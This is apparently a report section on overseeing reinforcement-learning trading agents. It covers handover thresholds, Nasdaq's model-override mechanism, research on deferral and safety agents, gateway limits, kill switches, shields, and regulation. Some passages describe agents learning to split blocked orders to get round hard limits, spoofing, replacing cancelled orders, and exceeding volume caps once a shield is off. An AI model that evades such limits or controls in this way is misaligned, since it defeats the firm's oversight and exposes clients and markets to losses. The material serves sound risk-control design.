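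None of these choices is neutral, because even holding carries the risk that the price will move. When an execution agent stops trading, the delay can create a cost that never appears in its own accounts. If it still has 60,000 shares to buy and the price rises by 20 cents before anyone resumes buying, the client pays an extra $12,000.

The best fallback depends on why the trigger fired. If the data feed has frozen, the supervisor should cancel the orders, because it cannot correctly price trades for a hedge or a fixed rule without data. If the market is unfamiliar but the data is sound, gradual selling may suit a market maker, while an execution agent can continue in equal slices. If a spoofing detector has fired, the firm needs to stop the agent from sending orders, but cancelling those already waiting would complete the suspicious pattern. If the supervisor does cancel them, someone should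 record why.

The threshold calculation used the same cost c whether or not the agent was competent, which the table suggests is too simple. Suppose the fallback costs $400 in an ordinary market but $3,000 in the kind of market that causes the agent to fail. A correct handover then saves $2,000 rather than $4,600, and the threshold rises from 8.4% to about 17%. To estimate that cost, the firm should test the fallback on the periods when the trigger would have fired, because its average performance over the whole year is a poor guide to how it performs in those periods.

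A human supervisor needs time to find out what the agent holds and what has gone wrong, so an automatic fallback usually has to act first. The fallback can cancel orders or block new positions within milliseconds, and the supervisor can then decide whether to hedge, sell or wait.

### Giving control back

If the supervisor takes and returns control at the same threshold, control can switch back and forth repeatedly, which engineers call flapping. Suppose the estimated probability of failure in ten successive minutes is 3%, 9%, 8%, 9%, 7%, 10%, 6%, 4%, 2% and 1%. With a single threshold of 8.4%, the supervisor takes control three times, at a total cost of $1,200. If it returns control only at 2% or below, it takes over once, at a cost of $400. The agent misses four more minutes of trading, worth at most $80.

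Yang and colleagues' turbulence rule has a single threshold, so if turbulence crosses it a few times in a week, a real fund could have to repeatedly sell all its shares and buy them back, at great expense.

Separate thresholds reduce flapping but don't guarantee that it stops. Heydari Shahna, Kim and Mattila (2026), in *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL*, studied a stricter condition for a 6,000 kg robot that switches between a learned policy and a recovery controller. They use a measure that falls to zero as the robot reaches its goal. The learned policy's last action before a handover can raise this measure, an increase they call a debt. Before the learned policy can return, the recovery controller must lower the measure by more than the largest possible debt and stay in control for a minimum time.

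If the largest debt is 3 and recovery must reduce the measure by 5, each recovery starts at least 2 lower than the one before:

next starting value ≤ last starting value − (5 − 3)

The measure can't fall below zero, so the switching must end. In 20 matched simulations, the robot reached its goal every time with this condition and 18 times without it, a small difference. In 24 trials with the real robot, control returned to the learned policy after all eight recoveries, but Heydari Shahna and colleagues did not verify that the robot met the conditions of their proof.

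A market maker could borrow the idea by letting the agent resume only after inventory has fallen by more than the agent can add in one interval. But the guarantee would not hold, because the proof relies on a recovery controller that always makes progress, and a firm can sell its inventory only if somebody wants to buy it.

After a fallback, the agent can also resume in a situation it never encountered in training. Suppose an execution agent had always sold at least half its order by the midpoint of each training run. If a supervisor pauses it for 25 minutes of an hour-long job, it may resume with 80% of the shares unsold and little time left. The trigger has cleared, but the handover has created a new distribution shift. The firm can include such interruptions in training, or let the fixed rule finish the order.

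#### Who may restore control

A program can safely return control to the agent when it can check that the cause of the handover has gone, as when a data feed returns and matches a second source. It can't make that check after a spoofing alert or an unexplained loss. The market may look calm again while the faulty policy is unchanged, so a person should find the cause before the agent resumes trading. That person should have the authority to refuse to restart the agent, and refusing may be easier for someone on the risk desk than for a trader who is waiting for the agent to finish an order.

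The agent's confidence is a poor reason to restore its control. Before restoring control, the supervisor needs to compare the agent's inventory with the exchange's records and cancel any orders missing from the agent's records. Meanwhile, the agent can calculate its decisions without sending orders, so that the firm can see whether the decisions make sense. The agent can then restart with small orders.

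### Nasdaq's Dynamic M-ELO

Nasdaq has used a similar design in live trading. Its Midpoint Extended Life Order (M-ELO) is a hidden order that trades halfway between the best bid and the best ask in the US market. It must wait a set time before it can trade, which makes it unattractive to fast traders who want to profit from a price change in the next few milliseconds. A longer wait gives patient investors more protection but makes them miss some trades. Nasdaq set the wait at half a second in 2018 and cut it to 10 milliseconds in 2020.

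In September 2023, the SEC, the US markets regulator, approved a version in which an RL model adjusts the wait. The approval document, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2023), describes the model and the separate mechanism that overrides it.

#### What the model controls

Each share starts the day with a wait of 1.25 milliseconds. Every 30 seconds, the model uses 142 data inputs to choose one of five actions for each share: leave the wait unchanged, or raise or lower it by 0.25 or 0.5 milliseconds. In normal conditions, the wait must stay between 0.25 and 2.5 milliseconds.

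Nasdaq trained the model in a simulation based on 380 shares in the first quarter of 2022. The reward favoured a higher fill rate and smaller price moves against the investor after a trade. Compared with a fixed wait of 10 milliseconds, the model raised the fill rate by 20.3% and reduced those price moves by 11.4% in simulation. Nasdaq adds the two figures to report a 31.7% improvement, although they measure different things.

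The model sets how long an order waits but places no trades. Investors still choose what to buy or sell, how much, and whether to use this order type. The model can therefore make an order wait too long or too briefly, but it can't build up a position.

#### How the override works

The model can't respond quickly to a shock because it needs five changes, and so at least two minutes, to go from the shortest wait to the longest. Nasdaq therefore added a "stability protection mechanism" that can act between the model's decisions.

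Whenever the best bid or ask changes, the system measures the gap between the highest and lowest midpoint over the last three seconds. It compares this gap with a threshold for that share, set so that as close as possible to 1% of the previous trading day would have been classed as unstable. If the gap exceeds the threshold, the wait rises to 12 milliseconds for the next 750 milliseconds.

In the worked example, the wait is 1.5 milliseconds and the previous day's threshold is $0.03. The midpoint has ranged from $10.00 to $10.05 in three seconds, so the mechanism starts. Five milliseconds later the prices change again and the range is still too large, which starts a new period of 750 milliseconds. At the next two price changes the range is no longer too large, so no new period starts. When the current period ends, the wait returns to 1.5 milliseconds.

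The model keeps making decisions while the override is active. If one of these 30-second decisions falls within the protected period, the wait instead returns to the model's latest choice when the override ends. No person has to approve the return. The fixed minimum period prevents the wait from changing back after every brief lull.

If the model's instruction does not arrive at a 30-second decision point, the system sets the wait to 12 milliseconds until a later decision point at which the signal is back. After a trading halt, it also uses a 12-millisecond wait until the next decision point.

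#### What the override can miss

The mechanism overrides the model whenever the market is unstable, however certain or uncertain the model is. It therefore leaves poor choices in place in a calm market and overrides even good ones in an unstable market. This crude trigger is reasonable because a false alarm does so little harm, which is rare among fallbacks for trading agents. On a day like the previous one, the test would class about four minutes of trading as unstable, and an order that arrived then would wait at most 11.75 milliseconds longer than otherwise.

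A threshold set from a single day can be too high or too low. After a very volatile day, the threshold for a share might be $0.30 instead of $0.03, so a move of $0.20 in three seconds would not trigger the mechanism. After a quiet day, ordinary trading could trigger it repeatedly. The test also runs only when the best prices change, so a frozen price feed would not trigger it.

#### Retraining and objections

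Nasdaq retrains the model every week outside market hours, starting from the existing version. If the new version is worse at the two objectives, Nasdaq discards it. Nasdaq may change the weight the model gives each input without asking the regulator, but it needs approval to change the inputs themselves, the range of waiting times, the size of the steps or the rules for the override. It must keep every version of the model. It warns traders if it expects retraining to change either objective by 10% or more.

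One commenter, R.T. Leuchtkafer, objected that the same order in the same market could get a different wait before and after retraining, and argued that this gave Nasdaq discretion that belongs to a broker and not an exchange. Another, Joseph Saluzzi of the broker Themis, questioned whether the order type needed to be so complex. The SEC agreed that the model's full details are "not readily intelligible" for most purposes and that nobody could easily predict its exact choices. It approved the system largely because fixed numerical limits apply whatever the model does. On discretion, it accepted that the model follows a set procedure, which stays the same between retraining sessions.

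#### The record since approval

Basar (2024) reported in *Nasdaq Finalizes Rollout of AI Order Type* that Nasdaq completed the rollout in the second quarter of 2024. Its chief executive, Adena Friedman, said that volumes and fill rates had each risen by 20%. The fill-rate gain is close to the simulated one, which is encouraging, but both figures come from the company, which charges a premium price for the order type. They don't cover price moves after a trade, which would show whether shorter waits had weakened investors' protection. They also don't cover how often the override acted or whether it helped.

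M-ELO was still in Nasdaq's rules in 2026. A regulatory notice on the exchange's planned night session, which Bureauify republished, states that Nasdaq will reject M-ELO orders during that session, but it doesn't give the model's recent performance. In July 2023, before the RL version began, M-ELO accounted for only about 0.12% of the value of US share trading.

### Deferring to a mentor

Nasdaq's override relies on a test that its designers wrote. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) instead studies an agent that hands over control when its own prediction of future reward becomes too low. The paper is mathematical and does not concern trading.

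The agent keeps a collection of possible models of the world and gives more weight to those that predict its experience well. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its designers make it consider models in which the reward could suddenly become −L, a very large loss. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and, as far as it can tell, a great deal to lose. This makes it reluctant to leave a comfortable position, and the "golden handcuffs" of the title refer to that reluctance.

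Before each decision, the agent calculates V, the average future reward it expects, with later rewards counting for less. If V is −1 or lower, a trusted policy called a mentor chooses the action. The mentor could be a person or a program. If the agent gives a probability q to receiving −L from now on, then:

V ≤ 1 − (L + 1) × q

A probability of 0.2% is enough to force a handover when L is 999, and 0.02% is enough when L is 9,999. Here L is a setting that makes the agent more or less cautious, whereas in the earlier calculation it was an estimate of a real loss.

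#### What the proofs guarantee

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent will never be the first to do something that a short program can recognise, provided L is large enough. An example might be sending an order for more than 10,000 lots. If no mentor has ever done this, the agent won't do it either. The required L is:

L ≥ 2^(K + C)

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event, and C is a constant. Each extra bit doubles the required L. A limit on order size needs only a short program, but a neural network that recognises spoofing needs a very long one, so L would have to be astronomically large. The legal definition of spoofing is harder still because it depends on intent.

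The protection also weakens once a mentor has taken the forbidden action, because the agent may copy it after enough examples. A mentor that occasionally spoofs would therefore undermine the guarantee.

A second result limits how often low predictions force a handover. Over the agent's whole life, the expected number is at most:

L ÷ (1 − γ) × ln(1 ÷ w)

Here γ is the discount factor, and w is the agent's initial weight on the true model of its world. The number is finite, so the agent eventually stops needing help for this reason. But the limit can be very large. Suppose L is 999, γ is 0.99 and a program of only 1,000 bits could describe the market, so that w is 2^(−1,000). The limit is then about 69 million decisions, or nearly 12 years of trading at one decision a second, though the true number could be much lower.

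The agent also hands over at random, so that it can learn from its mentors. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it eventually performs at least about as well as its best mentor almost all the time. The share of decisions that it leaves to mentors falls slowly towards zero. With γ at 0.99 and the schedule in their theorem, mentors would still make about 70% of decisions after the first million decisions, or 43 trading days, and about 26% after a billion. Even ignoring safety handovers, a firm that adopted this schedule would be relying on mentors to trade for most of the agent's useful life.

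#### The assumptions behind them

The proofs assume that the agent's collection of models includes the true one. For the safety result, the collection covers every environment that a program can simulate, so no computer can run the agent exactly, as Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge. They have run no experiments. They suggest that neural networks might approximate the agent, but the guarantees would not automatically apply to an approximation.

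The results also require rewards that never fall below a known minimum. A trading firm would have to rescale its profits and losses to fit, and that is difficult when it cannot name the worst possible loss.

The agent also doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad. A short program can recognise the first time a share price passes 150, so with a large enough L this harmless event would cause a handover. New highs, new contracts and changed trading hours are common in markets, so raising L to guard against more dangers causes more false alarms.

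The most important requirement for trading is that the mentor must be safe. It must know an acceptable action whenever it takes control, though it does not need to recognise every possible disaster. A robot's mentor may be able to stop the robot, but a trading mentor that takes over 40 lots in a falling market has no action that is certain to avoid a loss. It can still avoid the catastrophic actions that the theorem concerns, such as placing an enormous order, but the proof does not reduce its ordinary losses.

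### Learning when to intervene

A firm could instead train the supervisor by RL. *DESTA* (Mguni, Islam and colleagues, 2023) divides the work between two agents. A Task Agent pursues the ordinary reward, and a Safety Agent tries to prevent violations of safety rules. The Safety Agent sees the action the Task Agent proposes and can replace it before it takes effect.

The Safety Agent receives a fixed penalty for every intervention, which discourages it from taking control all the time. Suppose it estimates that the penalty for future violations will be 12 if the Task Agent proceeds and 3 if the Safety Agent intervenes. It should intervene if the fixed penalty is below 9. This resembles the threshold rule at the start of the section, except that the Safety Agent learns the expected penalties for violations from experience. Its objective doesn't include the Task Agent's reward, so the fixed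 penalty has to account for any profit lost by intervening.

Mguni and colleagues prove that one version of their learning method converges to the best intervention rule, and that a version with a simple approximation also converges. In practice, training was unstable when they tried to learn the rule and the expected costs together. They therefore learned when to intervene with a standard neural-network method that the proofs do not cover.

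They tested the system in small artificial environments: a network of routes, a simulated moon landing and a grid with dangerous squares. In the route test, reaching the goal earned 100 points and each step deducted 5, while places in an unsafe zone carried a 50% chance of a 100-point penalty. The system learned the shortest safe route, worth 70 points, faster than the methods it was compared with. It also made an existing unsafe policy safer without retraining it from scratch, which would be useful to a firm that already has a profitable agent.

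Such a supervisor would suit dangers that a firm can define and simulate. For example, it could learn that a market maker with a large inventory should stop buying several minutes before the close, while there is still time to sell. A fixed inventory limit might act too late. But designers would have to write the safety penalties as carefully as any other reward, because the Safety Agent would receive no penalty for a form of spoofing that they left out.

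DESTA's Safety Agent also learns from violations, so these have to happen in a simulator first. Golden Handcuffs is meant to hand over control in situations nobody has anticipated, but it also makes many needless handovers. DESTA can ignore situations that are new but harmless, but in a market unlike its simulator, the Safety Agent's estimates may be as wrong as the Task Agent's.

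## Automated limits and kill switches outside the agent

Firms rely on pre-trade controls in addition to any supervisor that estimates the agent's competence. These controls apply fixed limits to every order, regardless of the agent's confidence, and normally run in a gateway, a program between the trading system and the exchange. FMSB describes gateway controls as sitting outside the AI layer, where they cap the exposure a model can create.

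### One order through the gateway

Suppose an execution agent is selling 100,000 shares for a client. It has sold 60,000, another 5,000 are waiting in the order book, and the best bid is $50. The agent now sends an order to sell 4,000 shares at $49.95 or better. With some invented limits, the gateway makes these checks:

| Check | Limit | This order |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | No more than 1% below the best bid ($49.50) | $49.95 |
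| Maximum size | 5,000 shares | 4,000 shares |
| Maximum value | $250,000 | $199,800 |
| Total for the client's order | 100,000 shares | 69,000, including this order |
| Client's credit limit for the day | $10 million | $7.2 million, including this order |
| Duplicates | No identical order within half a second | None |
| Message rate | 50 messages a second | 12th message this second |

The order passes, so the gateway releases it and adds it to the running totals. If it had failed any check, the gateway would have rejected it before it reached the exchange.

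Now suppose the messages confirming the agent's trades stop arriving. The agent's inputs still show the 4,000 shares as unsold, so it sends the same order again every second. The duplicate check misses these orders because they are more than half a second apart, and each one is within the price and size limits. But the gateway keeps its own count. It releases seven more orders, which brings the total to 97,000 shares, and rejects the eighth, which it would have released if it had relied on the agent's count.

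ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) addresses this kind of loop. ESMA expects firms to check the client's original order, each smaller order the algorithm splits it into, and the cumulative total, because checks on the smaller orders alone can't catch an error in how the algorithm splits the original.

A market maker has no client order to cap its total, so the gateway needs a position limit. The limit has to count orders that are still waiting:

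largest possible holding = current inventory + waiting buy orders + new buy order

If the agent holds 40 lots and the limit is 50, a gateway that counted only completed trades could release five orders to buy ten lots each. The agent would hold 90 lots if they all filled.

#### When the gateway rejects an order

Firms must have hard blocks, which stop an order, and ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks, which warn a trader at a lower threshold. A trader may override a soft block, preferably through a deliberate step such as re-entering the order. An agent that trades every second leaves no time for this, so its firm has to choose between pausing the agent at each soft block and treating the block as an alert.

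Traders should not be able to bypass a hard block by splitting a rejected order into smaller ones. This rule is difficult to apply to an execution agent because its job is to split orders. If the gateway rejects an order for 8,000 shares, the agent may send two for 4,000, and it may learn to do this if its training included rejections. The limit on the running total therefore matters more for this kind of agent than the limit on a single order.

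### Monitoring after release

Some dangers only become visible after orders have traded. A daily loss limit measures the loss since the start of the day, while a drawdown limit measures the fall from the highest point. Suppose both are set at $20,000, and a market-making agent is up $30,000 by late morning but only $8,000 by noon. The drawdown limit triggers because the agent has lost $22,000 since its peak, but the daily loss limit does not, because the agent is still up on the day.

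Both limits depend on how the firm values the agent's inventory. In the earlier example of an agent that bought 50 lots in response to its own price impact, the accounts showed a profit throughout the buying, so a loss limit would not have stopped it. A position limit of 20 lots would have blocked its third purchase.

Firms also reconcile their records by comparing their own log of orders and positions with those of exchanges, brokers and clearing firms. If the agent's log shows no inventory and the clearing firm's shows 40 lots, every limit calculated from the agent's log is wrong. The safest response is to block new positions until someone explains the difference.

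Another control switches a strategy off once it has repeated its trades a set number of times, and a member of staff must then switch it back on. For an RL agent, the firm has to decide what counts as a repetition. A policy may make a decision every second, so a limit on decisions would soon stop an agent that is working properly. A limit on consecutive purchases would be more useful for a market maker. ESMA lets firms omit this control where it doesn't suit the strategy, provided they justify the omission in their annual self-assessment.

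### What a kill switch leaves behind

A kill switch should block new orders from the agent before cancelling its open ones. Otherwise, the agent may detect that its orders are gone and replace them. The firm must also wait for the exchange to confirm each cancellation, because an order can still trade while the cancellation request is in transit.

ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that EU firms can combine switches and procedures instead of using a single button connected to every system, as long as one decision can immediately withdraw all their orders or any chosen group of them. This lets a firm stop one faulty agent without withdrawing every other desk's orders.

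Like the fallbacks compared earlier, cancelling orders leaves the agent's inventory in place, and it can increase the firm's risk. Suppose a market maker has just bought 10,000 shares at $50 and has an order waiting to sell index futures as a hedge. The kill switch cancels that order and leaves the firm with $500,000 of unhedged shares. If the shares fall by 2% before anyone acts, the firm loses $10,000. The agent's loss limit can't prevent this, because switching off the agent doesn't stop its inventory from losing value.

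#### Limits that block the exit

A badly designed limit can also stop a firm from reducing its risk. Suppose an agent holds 60 lots when the risk desk cuts its position limit from 80 to 50. A simple gateway might reject every order, including orders to sell, while the position is over the limit. If the price then falls by 2, the firm loses 120 on lots it was trying to sell.

A better rule allows a sale if:

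waiting sell orders + new sell order ≤ lots held

If the agent owns 60 lots and already has orders to sell 40, it could offer another 20. An order to sell 30 would also look like a reduction in risk, but if every order filled, the agent would have sold ten lots it didn't own.

Price collars are harder to set. If a 1% collar uses a reference price of $50 from a minute ago and the best bid has since fallen to $48, it rejects every sale at the current bid. Updating the reference price solves that problem but lets the collar follow a crash downwards. Ten successive sales, each 1% below the previous bid, could take the price from $50 to about $45.22 without breaching the collar. A second collar that limits the fall over the whole minute would stop this sequence, but it would also block a firm that urgently needed to sell in a genuine crash.

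Message limits can also stop an agent from withdrawing its own orders if cancellations count towards the limit and the agent has used up its allowance. Firms can avoid this by reserving some capacity for cancellations and giving the kill switch a separate connection.

### What the rules require

In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange or similar venue, including those that provide access to clients. The EU equivalent is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known as RTS 6, which the UK kept in its own law. RTS 6 also covers testing before release.

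| | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU and UK RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Price and size | Reject orders outside appropriate limits | Price collars and maximum order values and volumes |
| Total exposure | Credit or capital limits for each customer and for the broker | Market and credit risk limits |
| Repetition | Reject orders that appear to be duplicates | Switch off a strategy after a set number of repeated executions |
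| Message rate | No explicit duty | Maximum message limits |
| Kill switch | No explicit duty | Ability to cancel any or all orders immediately |
| Monitoring | Immediate trade reports to surveillance staff | Real-time alerts within five seconds of an event |
| Control | Broker's direct and exclusive control, with a narrow exception | Monitoring by the trader and by an independent risk function |

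The US rule lets the broker set its own numerical limits, but its controls must be "reasonably designed". The broker must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Because the broker has exclusive control of its financial limits, a client that runs its own agent through the broker, such as a hedge fund, can't loosen them, even if the client also has its own limits. A broker may delegate some regulatory checks to a client that is itself a registered broker, but the delegating broker remains responsible for them.

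RTS 6 covers daily operations in more detail. Firms must identify which algorithm and which trader or client sent each order, and reconcile their records in real time where exchanges and brokers supply the data in real time. Their kill switch only has to cancel orders, but separate provisions require a policy on using it, another way to manage the remaining positions, and a means of shutting down an algorithm without disrupting the market. Firms may send an order that their controls have blocked only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, and only after the risk function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

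The five-second deadline is for alerting staff when an algorithm trades unexpectedly or triggers an exchange's circuit breaker. A person still has to respond to the alert. At the message limit in the earlier example, an agent could send 250 messages in five seconds, so the alert cannot replace checks at the gateway.

#### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In June 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 611, which requires US trading venues to have procedures to prevent trades at worse prices than other venues display. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026) lists Rule 15c3-5 among the rules that would need matching amendments. Rule 15c3-5 mentions Rule 611 in an exemption for brokers that route orders on behalf of exchanges, so the amendment would probably not change the main risk checks. But a firm's own price checks would matter more if venues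 no longer had to have procedures to prevent these trades. Comments were due by 17 August, according to Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026).

ESMA's 2026 briefing leaves RTS 6 unchanged but gives supervisors a more detailed description of good controls. It followed a 2024 review, prompted by a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, which found that most firms had pre-trade controls but that these were not always robust. The briefing lists RL among the technologies whose trading signals firms should consider when they set their limits. It also states that the head of a trading desk is not independent of the desk's traders, and that an IT department lacks the authority to challenge them.

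ESMA also recommends coding hard blocks into the trading algorithm itself where possible. For an RL agent, that adds a layer of protection but can't replace a separate gateway.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority recently reviewed ten firms that trade with their own money. The review creates no new obligations, according to GRIP's *FCA shares findings following UK review of algorithmic trading controls*. The law firm CMS reports that most of the firms understood RTS 6 well, but that their compliance varied significantly.

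### Shielding

A gateway that rejects an order leaves the agent to decide what to do next. A shield instead replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one, usually the closest. Suppose an agent may trade at most 10% of the volume on an exchange and may not sell more than 0.5% below the best bid. If 2,000 shares traded in the last minute and the agent tries to sell 300 at $49 when the bid is $50, the shield changes the order to 200 shares at $49.75:

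- permitted size = the smaller of the proposed size and α × market volume
- permitted price for a sale = the higher of the proposed price and (1 − β) × best bid

Here α is 10% and β is 0.5%. The other 100 shares remain unsold, and the agent can try again in the next interval.

Borjigin and He (2025), in *Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits*, tested a shield with these two rules on an RL execution agent. A third rule banned the agent from trading with itself, but the experiment could not test this rule because the agent could only sell. During training, the agent also received a penalty whenever it proposed an action that the shield had to change.

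The agent had to sell 100,000 shares in a day on two simulated exchanges, making one decision a minute. More than 1,000 artificial traders made up the rest of the market, including some who followed price trends and could amplify the agent's impact. Borjigin and He trained the agent on 4,000 simulated days and tested it on 100 new ones. They measured the cost in basis points (hundredths of a percent) relative to the starting price.

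| Strategy | Average cost | Standard deviation | Highest share of a minute's volume | Recorded violations per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL with shield | 2.15 | 1.8 | 9.8% | 0 |
| RL without shield | 2.05 | 2.5 | 15.3% | 1.7 |
| Slices matched to expected volume | 2.45 | 1.6 | 10.0% | 0 |
| Equal slices | 2.80 | 1.1 | 10.0% | 0 |
| Sell everything at once | 5.50 | 4.5 | About 100% | 0 |

Because the shield makes violations impossible by design, its small effect on trading costs is the more informative result. On a $10 million order, the shielded agent would have paid $2,150 on average, compared with $2,050 without the shield, and the difference was not statistically significant. The shielded agent also outperformed the rule that matched its slices to expected volume, even though Borjigin and He had supplied that rule with the simulator's volume pattern in advance.

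Some of the study's claims don't match its own figures. Borjigin and He write in the abstract that the agent had lower variance than the standard rules, but both slicing rules had more consistent costs. They also write that the agent still clearly outperformed the standard rules in a test with a half-second network delay, but its cost had risen to about 2.55 basis points, while the volume-matching rule stayed at about 2.4. The last row of the table also raises doubts about how they counted violations, because a strategy that took almost all of a minute's volume should have broken the 10% rule.

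When Borjigin and He halved the number of market makers and random traders, the shielded agent's cost rose to about 3.1 basis points. The agent without a shield paid about 3.0 but took 15–20% of the volume. They did not test a market so quiet that the 10% limit would prevent the agent from finishing the order, but they suggest an emergency override with human approval for that case.

#### What the compliance proof leaves out

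Borjigin and He also designed a way for a firm to prove, without revealing its trades, that its agent obeyed the rules. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true while keeping the underlying data secret. A program would take the agent's secret actions and the public market data, check every step against the rules and produce a short proof that a regulator could verify.

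They did not generate any such proofs, but checked the trading logs in the ordinary way and used a mock verifier. Even a real proof of this kind would only show that the firm knows a sequence of actions that obeys the rules. To show that these were the orders the exchange received, the firm would have to tie the proof to the exchange's records.

The volume rule can also fail because the shield calculates the limit from recent volume, and the coming minute's volume is not yet known. If 2,000 shares traded in the last minute, the shield permits a sale of 200. If only 1,000 shares then trade, the agent's sale accounts for 20% of the volume despite staying within the shield's limit. A proof based on the same estimate would certify the trade as compliant.

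### Where fixed limits fail

A limit only detects what it was designed to measure. The spoofing agents described earlier placed and cancelled orders that could each have passed every gateway check. FMSB therefore recommends independent controls that look for prohibited patterns, especially for market-making agents that act with little human input. It also describes a hypothetical case in which RL market makers at two firms withdraw quotes at the same time and worsen a price swing. Pre-trade controls can't prevent this because they can only block orders, not make an agent send them.

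Several agents can also create a dangerous position together. If ten agents each have a limit of 50 lots and all buy the same share, the firm can hold 500 lots without any of them breaching its limit. A firm-wide limit solves this within one company, but no firm can see how many lots its competitors' agents hold.

#### Wrong thresholds

Firms need different order limits for different shares, because a maximum of 5,000 shares may be trivial for a large company's stock but half a day's trading for a small company's. Limits that are too tight also raise costs. In Borjigin and He's simulations, lowering the volume cap from 10% to 5% raised the agent's cost from 2.15 to about 3.5 basis points, whereas raising the cap to 50% reduced the cost only to about 1.85.

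Some US brokers have set unreasonable credit and capital thresholds and failed to document their reasoning, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, a summary of findings by the brokers' self-regulator. ESMA expects firms to count how often each limit triggers. These counts help identify limits that are too tight, but a limit that never triggers may be well chosen or too loose. The firm can tell which by sending faulty orders through the gateway in a test environment.

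ESMA also regards it as good practice, where feasible, to update limits during the day as conditions change. But if a firm widens its price collars whenever volatility rises, an agent that causes volatility will loosen its own limits.

#### Shared data and software

A separate gateway offers little protection if it relies on the same faulty data as the agent. If both treat a volume reported in shares as lots of 100, as in the earlier example of mismatched units, 2,000 shares become 200,000. The 10% rule then permits an order for 20,000 shares, ten times the actual volume. A second data source would expose the error, as would a fixed maximum order size that doesn't depend on market data.

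Shared software causes similar problems. If the gateway and the agent use the same code to calculate inventory, one bug can make both calculations wrong. In 2012, ordinary trading software caused losses at the US broker Knight Capital, the best-known case of a firm's controls failing to contain a software error.

#### Learning to work near the limit

A human trader may treat a position limit as an emergency boundary and usually stay well below it. An RL agent has no incentive to leave that margin unless its reward function provides one. Suppose traders with a limit of 100 lots normally hold 20. If the price falls by 2 per lot, a trader loses 40, but an agent that has learned to hold 100 lots loses 200. A firm that replaces its traders with agents and keeps the old limits could therefore take five times as much risk. It should either set aside capital as if the agent were always at its limit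 or penalize the agent in its reward function for approaching the limit.

Borjigin and He's results suggest that agents use most of the volume they are allowed. With the shield on, the agent's highest share of volume was 9.8%, just below the cap. When they switched the shield off partway through one run, the agent soon took about 20% of a busy minute's volume. It had received penalties for proposing trades above the cap throughout its training, but these were not enough to keep it within the limit. If a shield fails in live trading, the firm should therefore stop the agent immediately and not rely on what it learned while the shield was working.

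Other traders may also learn where the limit is. Borjigin and He point out that competitors who know an agent will never exceed 10% of volume could trade ahead of it. If the agent still has 50,000 shares to sell and about 2,000 shares trade each minute, the limit means it needs at least 250 minutes to finish. A competitor that works this out can sell first and buy the shares back more cheaply as the agent pushes the price down.

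## What human supervisors catch and miss

Even with fixed limits, people still have to decide whether to override a warning, accept a change to a strategy or restart an agent after an unexplained loss. A person with enough time can use knowledge that neither the agent nor the gateway has. But people overlook warnings, trust faulty screens and lose skills they rarely practise.

### Why supervisors miss things

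People struggle to keep watching a system that nearly always works. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour, an effect known as vigilance decline. A trader who monitors an RL agent has a similar task, because the agent may behave normally for weeks.

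Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's output. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some without. People with the aid missed events that it failed to report, and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. People without the aid monitored better. An uncertainty alarm on a trading desk could similarly make traders less likely to notice failures that don't trigger it, such as spoofing by an agent whose uncertainty is low.

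Alert fatigue sets in when most alarms are false. With 234 false alarms and two correct ones a day, as in the earlier example, a supervisor who dismisses every alarm unread is right 99% of the time.

A supervisor's loss of skill matters once they have taken over from the agent. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand, but they had more trouble with the mental work that the automation usually did, such as tracking their position and recognising failed instruments. A trader who takes over from an agent would probably still know how to enter an order but might struggle to work out what the firm holds or whether a price feed is reliable.

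Traders get little practice from real handovers. If an agent hands over control 20 times a year to a desk of ten traders, each trader handles about two. Firms can add practice by replaying past handovers in a simulator or running the desk without the agent on quiet days.

These experiments show how supervision can fail, but none of them involved traders, so they don't show how often it fails on a trading desk. The best-documented trading case involved a person's typing error and hundreds of warnings.

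### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The trader typed 58 million into the box for index units instead of the one for dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so this created a basket of sell orders worth $444 billion. A conventional algorithm, not a learning agent, split the orders into smaller ones based on past trading volumes.

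Two regulators investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces what happened to the basket:

| Stage | Number of share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
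| Rejected by the execution system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trader checked the size of the basket. The box the trader looked at normally multiplied the number of units by the index price, but its price feed was down and the software used −1 as the price. The box therefore displayed −58,000,000, which matched the number the trader expected. Other boxes on the same screen showed the correct value.

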